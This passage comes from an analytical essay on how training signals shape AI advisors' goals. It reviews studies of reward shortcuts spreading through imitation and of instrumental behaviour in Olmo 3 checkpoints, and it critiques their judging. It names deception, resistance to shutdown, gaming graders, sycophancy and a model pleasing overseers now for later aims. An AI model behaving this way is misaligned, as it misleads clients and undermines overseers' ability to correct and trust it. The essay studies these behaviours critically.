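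The third flaw is the most relevant to advice, because clients often rely on how confident an advisor says it is. If training rewards high confidence without checking whether it is justified, the advisor can become overconfident even as its advice improves.

In the same study, models trained to copy the answers of a model that had learned a shortcut could pick up the shortcut too, even though they had received no reward for it. In several cases, a shortcut was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than from one that had copied it. Developers now often train new models on text written by other AI models. Imitating such text is less safe than the usual argument for copying human advisors would suggest, because the model that wrote it may have learned its habits from a flawed reward.

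It is less clear how widely the shortcuts spread to other tasks. An earlier abstract of the work, *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*, described them as generalizable skills that models consistently learned. The ICML version describes the learning as frequent rather than consistent, and the transfer to other tasks as limited.

### A rate that rose and then fell

If training on results gave models a general tendency to seek power or preserve themselves, more of that training should make such behaviour more common. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this increase in Olmo 3. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would find the same intermediate steps useful, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources.

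Researchers gave 76 written scenarios to 16 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. In one scenario, the model manages a five-day project and has to report on its first day after a team member falls ill. The boss in the scenario cares only about results and may replace the model. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for behaviour such as deception or resistance to shutdown, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored the same responses as a check.

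| Stage of training | Instrumental responses, by GPT-4o's scores | GPT-4o's average score | Agreement between the two judges | Agreement if Gemini had flagged nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 0.30 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 0.39 | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 0.42 | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 0.29 | 77.6% | 77.6% |
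| Final model | 11.8% | 0.22 | 88.2% | 88.2% |

In the smaller model, the rate peaked early in reinforcement learning and ended at less than half its starting level. Comparing only the beginning and end of training would have missed the early rise. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end of training, but the researchers did not test the stages in between.

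Each of the 76 scenarios moves the rate by 1.3 percentage points. Between imitation training and the final model, 13 responses stopped counting as instrumental and 3 started to. The paper's abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for this fall, but its main text gives 0.009 and 0.02 for the same two tests. The discrepancy doesn't matter much, because a simple sign test on the 16 changed responses gives about 0.02. The same test gives about 0.08 for the rise after preference training, so that rise could more easily be chance. The fall is also smaller in the average scores, at about a quarter.

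A bigger problem is that the rise and fall seem to depend on GPT-4o's judgement alone. Gemini, the other judge, seems to have scored almost every response close to zero at every stage. The two judges agreed on 69% of responses on average, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate, but the last column of the table shows that they would have agreed about as often if Gemini had never found any instrumental behaviour. The average difference between the judges' scores is also nearly equal to GPT-4o's average score. Either Gemini disagreed with GPT-4o about nearly all the supposed cases, or something went wrong with its scoring.

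The test also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, but Olmo's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer during reinforcement learning. If the final model reached the limit while still reasoning, GPT-4o may have judged many unfinished responses, which could have lowered the rate.

Olmo's training doesn't fit the categories of imitation, approval and outcomes, so the table isn't a comparison of the three. At the imitation stage, the model copied answers written mostly by other AI models, not by human advisors. For preference training, the developers paired an answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, with one from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, and trained Olmo to prefer the first. No person rated the pairs, so a rise at this stage isn't evidence about the effects of human approval. The feedback in the last stage combined checkable results with another model's ratings of chat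 answers.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that checking a model's mathematics and code gives it little reason to seek resources or resist shutdown, which seems plausible. They also suggest that a penalty for moving away from a reference model may have limited how much training changed the model. This explanation fits the last stage, reinforcement learning, less well because Olmo's developers removed the penalty there.

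Their result doesn't conflict with the one for o3. A model could pay more attention to its grader and also talk less about avoiding shutdown, particularly if the grader rewards only correct answers. For the same reason, the fall in talk about avoiding shutdown is only weak evidence about an advisor whose reward depends on events in a client's life, since money and influence would often help bring those events about.

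### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trained the same advisor separately on approval, outcomes, judged reasoning and imitation, and then tested which goals each version had learned. Some earlier experiments did part of this. Liang and colleagues gave a shopping chatbot either immediate or hindsight ratings, and Wen and colleagues rewarded models for either approval or correctness. They measured honesty, accuracy and usefulness, which is not enough to tell a goal from a habit. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot's dishonesty carried over to a new setting, but they did not compare it with a version trained on results.

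A fair comparison would start with identical copies of one model and give them the same client questions. The copies trained with rewards would need similar amounts of reinforcement learning, because the grader gap in o3 grew during training. Otherwise, an advisor trained lightly on ratings might look safer than one trained heavily on profits just because it had less training.

The belief test could then help to identify the goals. Højmark and colleagues think their method could measure other tendencies, such as sycophancy, but have not explored this much. The test would need some changes for advisors, because the original version sets the grader's preferences against the user's, and under approval feedback the user is often the grader. Researchers would have to separate what a client rates highly from what serves her interests. One copy of the advisor might learn that shopkeepers give their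 best ratings to encouragement but do better after blunt criticism, and the other copy might learn the reverse.

An advisor that followed the ratings in both cases would be seeking approval, and one that followed the clients' interests would be trying to help. If both copies kept encouraging everyone, they would probably have a habit of encouragement instead. For advisors trained on profit, the invented documents could describe accounts that include or leave out the cost of closing a failed branch. An advisor that recommended riskier branches when the accounts left out this cost would be responding to the measurement rather than the shop's real finances.

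Even if tests clearly showed that one signal produced more reward-seeking than another, they would not show why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, proposes a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. If ratings made an advisor more sycophantic, such measurements might show whether raters had rewarded flattery directly or it had generalized from other behavior they rewarded.

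It is also unclear how much developers should worry if they find that a model seeks reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* begins by asking whether such models are harder to align. The most worrying case is a model that pleases its overseers now to achieve something else later. The belief test can't distinguish that model from an advisor that simply wants good ratings, because both would respond to the invented documents in the same way.
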